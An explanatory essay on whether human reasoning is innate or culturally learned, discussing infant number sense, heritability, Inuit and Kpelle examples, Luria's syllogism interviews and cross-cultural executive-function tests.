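# How much of human reasoning is learned from culture and how much is innate

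## The question and the main positions

Human reasoning rests partly on abilities that develop in nearly everyone and partly on tools that people learn from one another, such as number words, written arithmetic and formal argument. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much each contributes. The disagreement now also matters for AI. Language models are AI systems first trained to predict text, mostly written by people. They learn from a vast record of those tools, so forecasts of what they can do depend partly on how much of human ability that record contains.

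Number is an example of both kinds of ability. Infants respond to approximate number without being taught. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) reports that newborns who hear a string of syllables look longer at a picture showing roughly the same number of objects. They do this when the numbers being compared are 4 and 12, but not when they are 4 and 8. By six months, infants succeed at the two-to-one ratio. If ten objects go behind a screen and five come out again, they look longer when the screen lifts to reveal ten objects than when it reveals five.

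Almost everyone who can write "10 − 5 = 5" today learned how from somebody else. People who behaved in recognizably modern ways lived in Africa by 70,000 years ago, according to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011). Writing appeared only 5,000 to 6,000 years ago, which the psychologist Heyes argues in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019) is too recent for anyone to have evolved genes for reading. So people apparently had the brains for written sums for more than 60,000 years before they wrote any. Some of that delay must reflect a lack of need, since foragers have few accounts to keep.

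### Terms

Reasoning skill is the ability to draw sound conclusions or solve new problems, as shown by how a person performs on a task. An innate capacity is an ability that develops without teaching in nearly all people, across very different upbringings. It may be absent at birth and may need experience to appear. Spelke describes an experiment in which the psychologist Eleanor Gibson raised cats in the dark, then set them on a platform between two glass-covered surfaces, one just below the glass and one far below it. At first the cats walked onto both sides. After a few days in the light, they began to avoid the side that looked deep. They needed light for their vision to develop, but they had not learned from experience to fear the drop, because the glass had held them every time.

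Cultural inheritance is the knowledge, words, methods and habits of thought that a person acquires from other people through social learning, which includes watching, copying and taking instruction. Cumulative culture is culture that builds on earlier discoveries until it exceeds what one person could invent in a lifetime. One example is the hunting bow of the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada. Boyd and his colleagues explain that these hunters had only driftwood, horn and antler, and that a short bow made from these breaks easily if it is thickened for power. Inuit bows were therefore thin from front to back, wide near the centre, and curved backwards when unstrung to store more energy. Makers also attached a web of sinew to the back of the bow, where the material stretches. They lashed it on rather than gluing it, probably because no glue they had would hold in the damp cold.

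### Why there is no percentage

If culture and nature interact to produce human reasoning, it is meaningless to say how much of it comes from each. The geneticist Lewontin (2006) explained this general problem with interacting causes in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can divide the credit by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

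A simple calculation illustrates the same point. Suppose a skill is the sum of 2 units of innate capacity and 5 units of cultural inheritance. Without the inheritance, 5 of the 7 units would be lost, so one could fairly call the skill 71% cultural. If the two multiply instead, the total is 10, and removing either factor leaves zero. By the same test, each factor accounts for 100% of the skill, and the shares add up to 200%. Real abilities surely follow no formula this simple, but a newborn's rough sense of quantity and the numerals taught in school combine more like factors than like addends. A child with no grasp of quantity could not use numerals, and someone without numerals could do little long division.

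Heritability is the proportion of the *differences* between people in a given population that goes with differences in their genes. It equals V_G / V_P, the genetic variance divided by the total variance in the trait. It doesn't measure how much of a person's reasoning is innate, though people often read it that way. Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so a simple formula takes the correlation between identical twins, subtracts the correlation between fraternal twins, and doubles the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry works through an example for height, where correlations of 0.95 and 0.55 give 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. This means that genetic differences account for 80% of the variance in height among those twins, not that genes supplied 80% of any one person's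 height.

A trait can be innate but have low heritability. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* points out that genes largely explain why human hands have five fingers, yet much of the variation in finger number comes from accidents with power tools and machines. Heritability is also specific to one population at one time, and it can change as schooling spreads. Lewontin noted that a simple change in the environment may completely alter even a trait with a heritability of 1.0.

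Heritability is hard to estimate even as a measure of variation, because parents pass on habits and knowledge along with genes. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* reports that estimates for IQ range from 0.5 to 0.8 when models ignore cultural transmission from parent to child, and from 0.29 to 0.42 when they include it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology now think heritability is a poor guide to genetic causes. The philosopher Neven Sesardic strongly disagrees and accuses the critics of accepting superficial arguments. The dispute is partly empirical, about how large the interactions between genes and environments are. Even if Sesardic is right, heritability leaves out any inheritance that everyone shares, however much depends on it. In a town where every adult had learned the same numerals, for example, the numerals would contribute nothing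 to the variance in arithmetic, and the remaining differences might be mostly genetic.

Heyes accepts that no trait comes purely from genes or the environment, but thinks researchers can still ask where the *information* behind an ability came from. If a child's surroundings contain too little information to explain what the child can do, genes probably supplied some of it. If the surroundings contain enough, learning may explain the ability, and differences between people that match what others have passed on to them point to culture. Researchers can compare people who have some part of this inheritance with people who lack it, to see what the second group can still do.

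### Three meanings of "without culture"

Researchers have studied people who lack some part of culture, but no study has observed healthy people with none. The phrase "without culture" covers three quite different situations.

An adult in a farming or herding village who never went to school still has a language, a trade, stories, rules about property and a lifetime of practice in settling disputes. If such a person fails a logic test, we can learn something about schooling or the test, but not how a mind works without culture.

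Some people grow up without a conventional language. Deaf children whose hearing families know no sign language cannot take in the speech around them, and may communicate through homesign, a gesture system they invent themselves. These children still eat with their families, watch people use tools and learn a good deal by copying, but they miss language and whatever other people pass on only in words.

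In the third situation, people who have had an ordinary upbringing must invent one particular skill. Most laboratory studies of invention take this form. Participants who have to devise a tool or method already have language, schooling and years of experience handling manufactured objects. Failure is therefore more informative than success, which shows only that a person could work out one missing skill when they already had the rest.

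Cases of children whom adults have isolated or abused can't cleanly separate the effects of missing culture from those of other deprivation. The best-known is that of Genie, the pseudonym of a girl whom the Los Angeles authorities found in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her confined to a room for most of her life, usually tied down, and had punished her for making noise. She later learned many words but never acquired ordinary grammar. Her father had deprived her of speech, but also of adequate food, movement, play, affection and safety, and any of these losses could harm a developing brain. Researchers also never established whether she had an intellectual disability from birth. Isolating the effect of culture would require a healthy child to receive loving care from people who passed on no culture, which is impossible.

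### Individual ingenuity or accumulated knowledge

In 1870 Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued that it could not have produced the human intellect, because foragers had brains capable of philosophy but did not practise it. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, answers him in two steps. First, he argues that plants and animals protect themselves with poison, armour and speed, which change only over many generations, while people can overcome these defences within a lifetime by working out causes and effects and by cooperating. Selection therefore favoured minds that did this well. Pinker calls this way of making a living the "cognitive niche", a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Second, he argues that people use metaphor to apply their concepts of objects, forces and places to abstract subjects, and combine the results freely,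 as they combine words in a sentence.

Pinker gives the example of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognized an active burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else, smoked it with slow-burning material from old termite nests, and sealed the other exits wherever smoke rose. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. If Pinker is right, adults with no schooling should reason well about causes in matters they know, and people who lack a tool should often manage to improvise one. The hunt fits both predictions but does not settle much, because Pinker grants that earlier generations had handed down some of the skill. The use of the vine seems to have been improvised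 and the use of termite nests handed down, but we can't tell from the story how much the hunters' reasoning depended on each kind of knowledge.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning. They deny that this is enough to explain how humans live in so many habitats, which they attribute mainly to social learning. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, took two well-supplied ships in search of the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years, and every member of the expedition died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903 and survived after seeking out the Netsilik and learning from them how to hunt seals and make skin clothing. The Franklin case is an imperfect test of intelligence, because scurvy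 and perhaps lead poisoning weakened the crew, and their three-year food supply gave them little reason to practise seal hunting early on.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a stronger example. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required burying their possessions with them. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears other Inuit used to catch fish. They remembered these tools but could not recreate them. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and their population grew. Because they adopted the tools so quickly, it is hard to argue that they had no use for kayaks or nothing to build them from. On this theory, people cut off from those who know a complex skill should fail to rebuild it within a lifetime, even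 when they badly need it and know that it once existed.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, extend the theory from tools such as harpoons and kayaks to thought itself. They argue that culture supplies "thinking tools" such as number systems and fractions, along with people's standards for what makes a good reason or good evidence (whether a dream counts, for example). They expect larger and better-connected populations to invent more, so the same person will look more creative in a large network than in a small one. The benefit has a limit, because where everybody copies everybody, a mediocre solution can spread before anyone has developed a better one.

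### What infants start with

In her theory of core knowledge, Spelke proposes that individuals bring to this learning at least six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems work automatically from early infancy and last for life. Three-month-olds, for instance, expect a person to reach directly for an object once a barrier is gone, and look longer when the person still reaches the long way round. The theory predicts that people everywhere will share these systems and their limits, such as having only an approximate sense of large numbers until they learn to count.

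The core knowledge account predicts less about what sets humans apart, because Spelke finds the same systems, where anyone has tested them, in a range of other animals. These systems are also not enough on their own for a child to learn school mathematics, since preschool games that exercised only the approximate number sense produced no lasting gain in later mathematics learning. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in the individual. It is reasonable to ask for a mechanism, but the objection does not undermine the findings with newborns, who have had very little time to learn about number.

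Heyes thinks the genetic "starter kit" is much smaller and close to a chimpanzee's. In her view, genes made humans more tolerant of one another, more attentive to faces and voices, and better at learning and self-control in general. Newborns, for example, turn their heads for longer to follow a face-like triangle of blobs than the same triangle upside down. Heyes counts imitation, language and mindreading (the ability to work out what others think and feel) as "cognitive gadgets", distinctively human mental mechanisms that children acquire from other people, much as they learn to read through lessons. She would therefore expect people who miss the relevant social experience to lack the mechanism, while Pinker or Spelke would expect them to have it and lack only material for it to work on.

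Reading is good evidence for her view, because writing is too recent for genes to have adapted to it. Extending that view to language is much riskier, because language is far older than writing and the same argument does not apply. Pinker also holds that people can coin and pool words without a long-standing language community to learn from, which is nearly the opposite of what she predicts.

### Cooperation and argument

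Michael Tomasello's account starts from "shared intentionality", the capacity to pursue a goal jointly, with each partner aware that the other shares it. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) describe an experiment in which chimpanzees had learned one solution to a problem and then watched three others use a different one. The chimpanzees kept to their own method even when the new one would have brought a greater reward, while human children switched. In a group that learns so conservatively, improvements don't spread, because nobody with a working method adopts a better one. Teaching solves this problem, because an expert who needs a competent partner has a motive to press the better method on a novice. Language later let people state general rules, and then compare reasons for doing things one way or another. Tomasello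 calls the resulting accumulation of improvements the "ratchet effect".

The account implies that children who can interact should create shared conventions even without a model to copy, and that a person working alone should lose more than a store of facts. Its weak point is the claim that certain abilities are unique to humans. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that researchers have now found most of these abilities, including shared goals, in other species to some degree. The paper also reverses the causal order, suggesting that dependence on cumulative culture selected for better cooperation. O'Madagain and Tomasello concede that chimpanzees are better social learners than Tomasello's earlier work supposed.

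Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), also place reasoning in a social setting, but they define it more narrowly. They define inference as any process that produces new beliefs from old ones, and hold that most of it is unconscious. Reasoning requires awareness of the reasons for a conclusion. By this definition, an infant who expects five objects behind a screen is inferring but not yet reasoning. Mercier and Sperber hold that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge their arguments. They therefore expect people to argue well, to favour evidence for their own side, and to do badly alone on decontextualized tasks, which have arbitrary rules or materials and no practical purpose.

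Their most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and must pick the cards that could disprove the rule. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number. About 10% of people get it right alone, but the figure reached 80% in groups that discussed the problem. Transcripts show that most participants held out until somebody convinced them that their first answer was wrong, rather than copying whoever seemed cleverest.

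Good performance in argument does not prove that reasoning evolved for argument, since discussion also brings more ideas to a problem and catches more mistakes. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that Mercier and Sperber may be right about the origin but argues that reasoning has since taken on a second use, in solitary reflection and weighty decisions. How well people reason in these cases may depend on what they have learned. The Wason results don't settle this, because they come from comparing people alone with people in groups, not people who went to school with people who never did.

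## Syllogisms put to adults who never went to school

A syllogism is an argument in which two statements (the premises), if true, guarantee that a third is true. Psychologists often use the word loosely for any problem that states a general rule and a particular fact and then asks a question. In the best-known example, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told people that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are. Anyone can answer without having seen the islands, so the problem tests whether a person will draw a conclusion from words alone.

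### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

In 1931 and 1932 Luria led two expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan). He and his colleague Lev Vygotsky held that people's ways of thinking come from the language, tools and work of their society. The Soviet government was opening schools in the region and merging small farms into collectives, so Luria could compare people already involved in these changes with neighbours who were still largely unaffected.

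Luria's *Cultural Differences in Thinking* describes five groups. The two with no schooling were illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants who still farmed independently. The other three, which had at least some training, were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, workers and officials on collective farms, and women at a teachers' school. The researchers talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, often two or three at a time, and introduced the problems gradually, as if they were riddles.

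Asked about the bears, a 37-year-old villager said that there were different sorts, that he had seen a black one, and that each place had its own animals. When the interviewer asked what the words implied, he said he could believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear, but he had never seen one himself and so could not say. A young Uzbek who was listening then gave the expected answer. The interviewer asked which of them was right, and the villager said, "What the cock knows how to do, he does."

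Luria also used problems that placed things the villagers knew in an unfamiliar setting. In one, villagers heard that cotton grows where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, and had to say whether cotton could grow there. *Looking for logic in all the wrong places* (Counihan, 2008) reproduces his scores. Of 15 illiterate peasants, nine solved the familiar kind at once, and the other six did so after the interviewer asked what followed from his words. On the unfamiliar kind, two succeeded at once, four succeeded after the same prompt, and nine never did. All 15 young farm activists with a little schooling solved both kinds at once.

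Luria concluded that the peasants reasoned very well about matters that concerned them directly, but "had not acquired the syllogism as a device for making logical inferences". He thought they distrusted premises from outside their own experience, took general statements as remarks about particular cases, and treated the sentences of a problem as unconnected. In one test he said that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, then asked whether gold rusts. One person who tried to repeat this said that precious metals rust and that precious gold rusts.

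He saw the same preference for practical experience when he asked people which objects belonged together. An illiterate peasant named Rakmat looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and insisted on keeping all four. He agreed that the first three were tools, but said that tools are useless without wood. Khan (2014), in *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*, reports that 21 of 26 illiterate peasants grouped objects only by how they are used together, while all 12 young people with a year or two of school grouped them by category. Rakmat's answer suggests that some of the 21 knew the category but considered it irrelevant.

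### Weaknesses in Luria's evidence

Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's book, explains that Luria went to Central Asia partly to find evidence of the intellectual benefits of socialism. The farm activists he compared with the peasants were young and politically involved, and had learned to plan work and hold discussions. Any of these differences could have helped them answer a stranger's questions, so their perfect scores can't be credited to schooling alone. The peasants may also have had reasons for caution unrelated to logic. During a campaign to take over private farms, it was probably wise to tell visitors from Moscow only what one had seen.

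Luria then fell out of political favor. According to Khan, official critics claimed that his theory portrayed Soviet policy as the work of people incapable of abstract thought. He had to leave his institute and moved into clinical psychology. Spinuzzi (2017) reports another charge from the period, that Luria "literally tormented the respondents" with his questions. The full results came out only in 1974, too late for anyone to go back and check them.

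Luria's published evidence is thin. The groups were small, and Counihan notes that he never explained how he decided whether an answer counted as a solution. Cole describes the whole work as an extended pilot project. At least one of Luria's other claims, that people who never learned to read do not see visual illusions, has failed a careful test. In *Do illiterates have illusions?*, Arunkumar, Van Paridon and colleagues (2021) tested 161 people in Chennai, India, from complete illiterates to fluent readers, and found no effect of literacy.

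The syllogism result has held up much better. Researchers have heard very similar answers in Liberia, Zambia, North America, the Netherlands and South Africa, where farms were not being collectivized. Unschooled adults do answer these problems differently, but researchers disagree about why.

### Logic problems in Liberia

The fullest early follow-up took place among the Kpelle, a rice-farming people of Liberia. Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971), in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*, began by reading complete arguments to a group of village elders and asking whether each was sound. The elders agreed that if everyone in the town eats rice and the chief is in the town, the chief eats rice. They rejected the argument that a man who has seen an animal in the bush must have seen a black deer, because only some of the animals there are black deer. A few accepted a fallacy, but the elders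 generally had no trouble judging the arguments.

People found it harder to produce a conclusion themselves, alone with an interviewer. One man heard that Flumo and Yakpalo always drink cane juice together and that Flumo was drinking it. He replied that Yakpalo was not drinking, because Yakpalo had gone to his farm that day. Another person heard that Spider and Black Deer, two characters from folk tales, always eat together and that Spider was eating. The person first objected, "But I was not there", then decided that Black Deer was eating too, but gave the reason that deer eat leaves all day.

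In one experiment the team gave three such problems each to 30 adults who could not read and 30 high-school students. The adults solved 27% of the problems that depended on "and", 37% of those that depended on "or", and 40% of those that depended on "if". The students solved 73%, 100% and 97%. The researchers also acted out some problems with a cola nut and a palm kernel under a cup, but this made no difference to the scores.

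A later experiment used yes-or-no questions, with nine people in each group. Unschooled adults got 65% right, when guessing would give about 50%. Children in second and third grade got 82% right, and those in the next grades up got 89%. The older pupils could explain their correct answers well, but the second and third graders were hardly better at this than the unschooled adults. The groups were too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but children seem to have learned to give the right answer some time before they could justify it.

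Refusals and mistakes look the same in a percentage of correct answers, so Sylvia Scribner, who worked with Cole in Liberia, sorted answers by the reasons people gave. Counihan reports that Kpelle villagers justified 22% of their answers from the premises and 68% from what they knew or believed. Kpelle students relied on the premises for 75% of answers, and American students for 82%. Scribner's figures don't include a separate refusal rate, because she counted "I don't know" as a miscellaneous answer in one analysis and as an answer from experience in another. But according to Counihan, most unschooled people in both Luria's and Scribner's studies at first declined to answer.

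A person who declines to answer a syllogism may still be reasoning. Scribner told one villager that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith was Kpelle. The villager said that he could answer if he knew Mr Smith in person, but that he didn't know him and so couldn't answer. He was arguing from a general condition to a particular case, and his argument is valid if by "if" he meant "only if", as people often do in conversation. The man who said that Yakpalo was on his farm was also reasoning consistently, from a fact he had supplied himself. Neither man would rely only on the interviewer's statements.

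Cole and his colleagues found that changing the subject matter could help people reason logically. In a small pilot study, they described two suitors who each threatened to kill a man unless he accepted a gift in exchange for his daughter. One suitor might require him to take money *or* sickness, the other money *and* sickness. Eight of the ten answers to problems with this pair of gifts were correct. To choose between the offers, listeners had to understand what "or" and "and" commit a person to, and they had a reason to care. People did less well when both gifts were bad, partly because some rejected the terms. In five cases, the person preferred death to bringing such misfortune on his family.

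In another of the Liberian experiments, high-school students did worse than unschooled adults on one type of problem. The students got every "and" problem right but only 17% of the "or" problems, while the adults got half of the "or" problems right. Each "or" problem contained the word "not" and, by an oversight, followed an "and" problem with a similar form and a positive answer. The students apparently attended so closely to the form of the questions that they took this contrast as a sign that the answer should be negative.

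### The distant planet

If unschooled adults can reason from strange premises but don't see why they should, a better explanation of the task ought to help. Dias, Roazzi and Harris tested this in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (2005) with two groups of Brazilian adults, one illiterate and unschooled and the other with limited schooling. Both groups received problems with a premise that was either unfamiliar or contrary to their everyday experience. Some problems came with only a minimal prompt. For others, the researchers asked people to think of the premises as facts about a distant planet.

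With the minimal prompt, both groups answered from experience, much as Luria's peasants had. When they imagined the planet, they reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from the premises. Nobody's experience could count for or against premises about that planet, so a person could accept them without seeming to claim they were true. The brief instruction to imagine the planet taught no logic and gave no practice, so adults who could reason this way after hearing it must already have had the ability to make the inference.

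Even with the prompt, the people with some schooling kept their lead, according to *Reasoning Across Cultures*, a later review of this research. They may have been quicker to accept the terms of the task, or better at holding the exact wording in mind. They may also have differed in ways unrelated to their lessons, since people who get even a few years of school often come from better-off families.

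### A stage of thought or a convention

One interpretation of these results draws on the theory of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children first make elementary deductions, then deductions tied to experience, and only later purely logical ones. On this reading, adults in societies without schools usually stop before the last stage, and their refusals show that they do not understand the problem. Supporters of this view accuse Cole and Scribner of explaining away a plain failure by supposing that people had better things to think about. The garbled repetitions that Luria recorded are good evidence for the view, because a person who merely distrusted the premises should still have been able to repeat them.

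Cole thinks instead that schooling changes where people apply ways of thinking they already have. Teachers constantly ask pupils to accept a statement, such as that a train leaves at noon, and answer from it alone. Someone who has never done this has no reason to accept a stranger's claim about bears without question. The speed of the change in Luria's own study supports Cole's view. Many of the collective-farm workers could barely read, and a short course is more likely to have taught them a new way to interpret questions than to have completed a stage of mental development.

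Counihan's interviews in Hamburg, a small town on the coast of South Africa, are also hard to reconcile with fixed stages. She gave 29 people problems in Xhosa and counted how often they answered from the premises. The six people with no schooling did so on 30% of problems that began with a statement about "all" of something and 50% of those that began with "if", though with so few people this difference could easily be chance. Recent high-school graduates did so on 73% and 85%, respectively. Counihan suggests that in ordinary speech people usually use "all" to describe how things happen to be, whereas they use "if" to ask the listener to suppose something.

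She also found schooled people who gave the kind of answers supposedly typical of unschooled people. One high-school student heard that a girl goes to East London if she has the taxi fare and wants to see her boyfriend. When asked what happens if the girl has no fare, the student said that she would borrow the money and go anyway. The student's grandmother was in the room, and the two had been arguing at home about such trips. In an earlier Soviet study by Peeter Tulviste, a 26-year-old with ten years of school heard that a man plays his instrument every morning. When the interviewer asked whether the man had played it the previous morning, the 26-year-old replied, "How should I know?" Peter Wason, whose card-selection task most people fail when alone, wondered whether even intelligent adults complete Piaget's final stage.

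The convention account also has problems. Haan (2007), in *How illiterates interpret syllogistic problems*, a master's thesis, began with the hypothesis that illiterate adults reason normally but don't know the rules of this kind of question. He interviewed more than 20 of them in the Netherlands, and most of the changes he made to clarify the task helped only slightly. He got much better results when he replaced the premises with objects. He showed people three red boxes with a ping-pong ball in each, closed them, moved them out of sight and brought one back. When he asked what was in it, about 70% of the answers were correct.

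Haan came to think that illiterate people often don't combine two spoken statements so that each limits what the other can mean, which resembles Luria's point about unconnected sentences. The boxes are an imperfect comparison, because someone who has just seen three balls can expect a fourth look to reveal another without deducing it. Still, his results suggest that schooling gives people practice in handling exact wording as well as a willingness to go along with the exercise. That practice could also help explain the lead that remained in the Brazilian results after the planet prompt.

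### Logic in young children

Children who have not started formal lessons offer another test of the stage-based reading. Hawkins, Pea and colleagues (1984), in *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms*, gave 24 syllogisms to 40 children aged four and five at private schools in Manhattan. A third of the problems were about invented creatures. In one, the premises were that every banga is purple and that purple animals always sneeze at people, and the question was whether bangas sneeze at people. Another third agreed with what the children knew, and the rest contradicted it. In one of the last group, a premise was that everything that can fly has wheels, and the question was whether birds have wheels.

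Children who heard the problems about invented creatures first averaged 7.5 out of 8 on those problems. On the problems that contradicted experience, children in all groups averaged about 1 out of 8. Guessing would have earned 4. The children scored lower because they consistently answered from what they knew about birds, just as Luria's peasants answered from what they knew about bears. The order of the problems also mattered. The children who began with invented creatures justified 52 of 80 answers to those problems from the premises, while no child in the other groups gave more than three such justifications in the whole session.

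These children came from a highly schooled society, and many had probably heard hundreds of stories that began with a pretence. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Harris therefore compared middle-class five-year-olds at school in England and Brazil with poor Brazilian five-year-olds who had never gone to school. A make-believe setting eliminated the difference between the children with and without schooling. The problems were simple and had valid conclusions, so the study doesn't show whether the children would have noticed when a conclusion did not follow. Still, it is hard to argue that unschooled adults lack a stage of reasoning that unschooled five-year-olds can reach with the help of make-believe.

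Psychologists have tested still younger children for logic using the disjunctive syllogism ("A or B; not A; therefore B"). In one experiment, infants of 12 and 19 months saw two objects with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, leaving only the object's top visible. When the screen dropped and revealed the other object, the infants could in principle work out which one was in the cup. They looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object. Their pupils also widened more at the moment they could have made the deduction than in scenes that required none.

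An infant could pass this test without thinking "one or the other". It might guess what is in the cup and replace the guess when the same object appears elsewhere. Similarly, toddlers who see that one of two cups is empty and look for a sticker in the other may only be avoiding the empty cup. Several animal species also search the other cup when the hidden item is food.

A version with four cups deals with the objection that children may just be avoiding the empty cup. The experimenter hides one sticker in the first pair of cups and another in the second pair, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance of holding one. A child who was just avoiding the empty cup would have no reason to prefer the certain cup to the other two. Three- to five-year-olds preferred it, but children of two and a half did not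 do so reliably. The younger children may have lacked the concept of "or", or four cups may have been too many to keep track of. By three, most children also understand words such as "or" and "not", so their success doesn't show that the inference can develop without language.

The ability to apply a general statement to a particular case may therefore well be innate. Adults who never went to school have it in several parts of the world, and so do children too young for formal lessons. The evidence that infants have an abstract concept of "or" is weaker, and none of these studies tested adults without a language.

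People learn to use this capacity on problems removed from their everyday context. They have to accept arbitrary premises, set aside what they know, keep to the exact words and give the premises as their reason. A sentence setting the problem on a distant planet can get people to do much of the first two for the length of an interview. The other two seem to take practice, which most people get at school.

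## Card sorting and memory tests in Namibia, Angola, Bolivia and Britain

Executive function is the set of mental processes that let people direct their attention and actions towards a goal instead of following impulse or habit. Richland and Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the building blocks of everyday cognition*, describe three main parts. Working memory keeps information in mind while a person uses it, inhibitory control suppresses distractions and automatic responses, and task switching moves attention from one set of rules to another. People needed at least two of these to answer Luria's question about the bears: working memory to hold the premises in mind, and inhibitory control to set aside what they knew about real bears.

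Psychologists usually assume that these abilities develop in all healthy children. Scores on the standard tests predict school success, physical health and intelligence, according to *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, and some countries use the tests to set norms for child development. But nearly all the children who have taken them grew up in industrialized countries where everyone goes to school. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, gave the tests to children in other settings, some of whom had never been to school.

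### The tests

In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, a child sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, and then sorts the same cards by another, such as shape. A red boat might go with the red cards under the first rule and with the boats under the second. In countries with universal schooling, almost all three-year-olds keep using the old rule after the experimenter asks them to change, while almost all five-year-olds switch.

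In the hand game, named after Luria, the experimenter makes a fist or shows an open palm, and the child copies the gesture for 15 turns. For the next 15, the child must make the opposite gesture, which means suppressing the habit they have just formed.

In the forward span test, a child hears a list of unrelated common nouns and repeats it in the same order. In the backward span test, the child repeats a similar list in reverse. Kroupin and his colleagues added another decontextualized task, a verbal fluency test in which children had two minutes to name as many members of a category, such as animals or foods, as they could.

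Unschooled adults had done badly on a similar task half a century earlier. Gay and Cole (1967), in *The New Mathematics and an Old Culture*, gave Kpelle farmers four cards with shapes that differed in form, colour and number, and asked them to sort them one way, then a second, then a third. Kroupin and colleagues recount that everyone managed the first sort, but 35% never made a second and 84% never made a third, despite unlimited time and explanations. In countries with universal schooling, children can usually sort this flexibly by age five.

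The comparison with five-year-olds is less alarming than it sounds, because these adults supported themselves by farming and ran their own households. The Kpelle test also seems harder than the usual children's test, in which the experimenter announces the new rule. Different Kpelle adults began with different features, so they were apparently choosing for themselves and had to discover each new way of sorting. On another of Gay and Cole's tests, Kpelle adults judged the lengths of sticks slightly better than American adults did.

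Researchers did little to follow up the Kpelle result with children. Kroupin and his colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies from 2006 to 2018 comparing executive function across cultures. Fifteen compared American or British samples with East Asian ones. Only three took place where schooling was limited, and every group in those three had at least some contact with schools.

### Four groups of children

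The new study compared 283 children in four groups. The 76 British children, aged 3 to 15, were visitors to a summer science event at the University of Nottingham. The 73 Bolivian children, aged 5 to 17, were Tsimane, a people of the Amazon who live by foraging and farming. They attended school but typically shared no language with their teachers.

The other two groups came from the Kunene region, on the border between Namibia and Angola, and belonged to the closely related Himba, Twa and Zemba peoples. One group had 70 children aged 6 to 18 who attended good schools, and the other had 64 children aged 5 to 17 who had no schooling. The mean ages of the four groups ranged from 7.7 in Britain to 11.7 among the schooled Kunene children, which should have put the British children at a disadvantage.

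An experimenter who had never met the children tested each one alone, in an empty classroom or a large tent, after a few minutes of introduction. Each test included a check that the child understood what to do. For example, the child had to sort correctly by the first rule in card sorting and copy the gestures in the hand game. At least 90% of every group passed the check for card sorting, at least 97% passed the check for verbal fluency, and every child passed the checks for the hand game and forward span.

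In card sorting, almost no British child over five stuck to the old rule. Among children over ten, none of the British did, compared with 1 of 41 schooled Kunene children (2%), 6 of 31 children in Bolivia (19%) and 7 of 20 unschooled Kunene children (35%). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two Kunene groups. But with only 20 unschooled children over ten, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from under a fifth to over a half.

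Kroupin and colleagues also report that, with age and sex held constant, unschooled Kunene children were 61.4 times "less likely" to switch than British children. The figure was 42.9 for the Bolivians and 7.9 for the schooled Kunene children. These numbers are odds ratios. The odds of switching are the probability that a child switches divided by the probability that the child doesn't. If 99% of British children switch, their odds are 99 to 1. Dividing 99 by 61.4 gives unschooled Kunene children odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a probability of 62%. Dividing the 99% itself by 61.4 would wrongly imply that fewer than 2% of them switch, when 13 of the 20 over age ten did.

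The table below gives the other results. The first three rows show differences from the British group, adjusted for age and sex. The last row shows the unadjusted percentage of children who could reverse at least two words, which every British child could do.

| Test | Schooled Kunene | Bolivia | Unschooled Kunene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand game: correct responses out of 15 | 1.6 fewer | 1.8 fewer | 3.1 fewer |
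| Verbal fluency: items named in two minutes | 13.1 fewer | 15.0 fewer | 14.8 fewer |
| Forward span: words recalled | 1.2 fewer | 0.9 fewer | 1.4 fewer |
| Backward span: reversed two words or more | 91% | about 50% | 22% |

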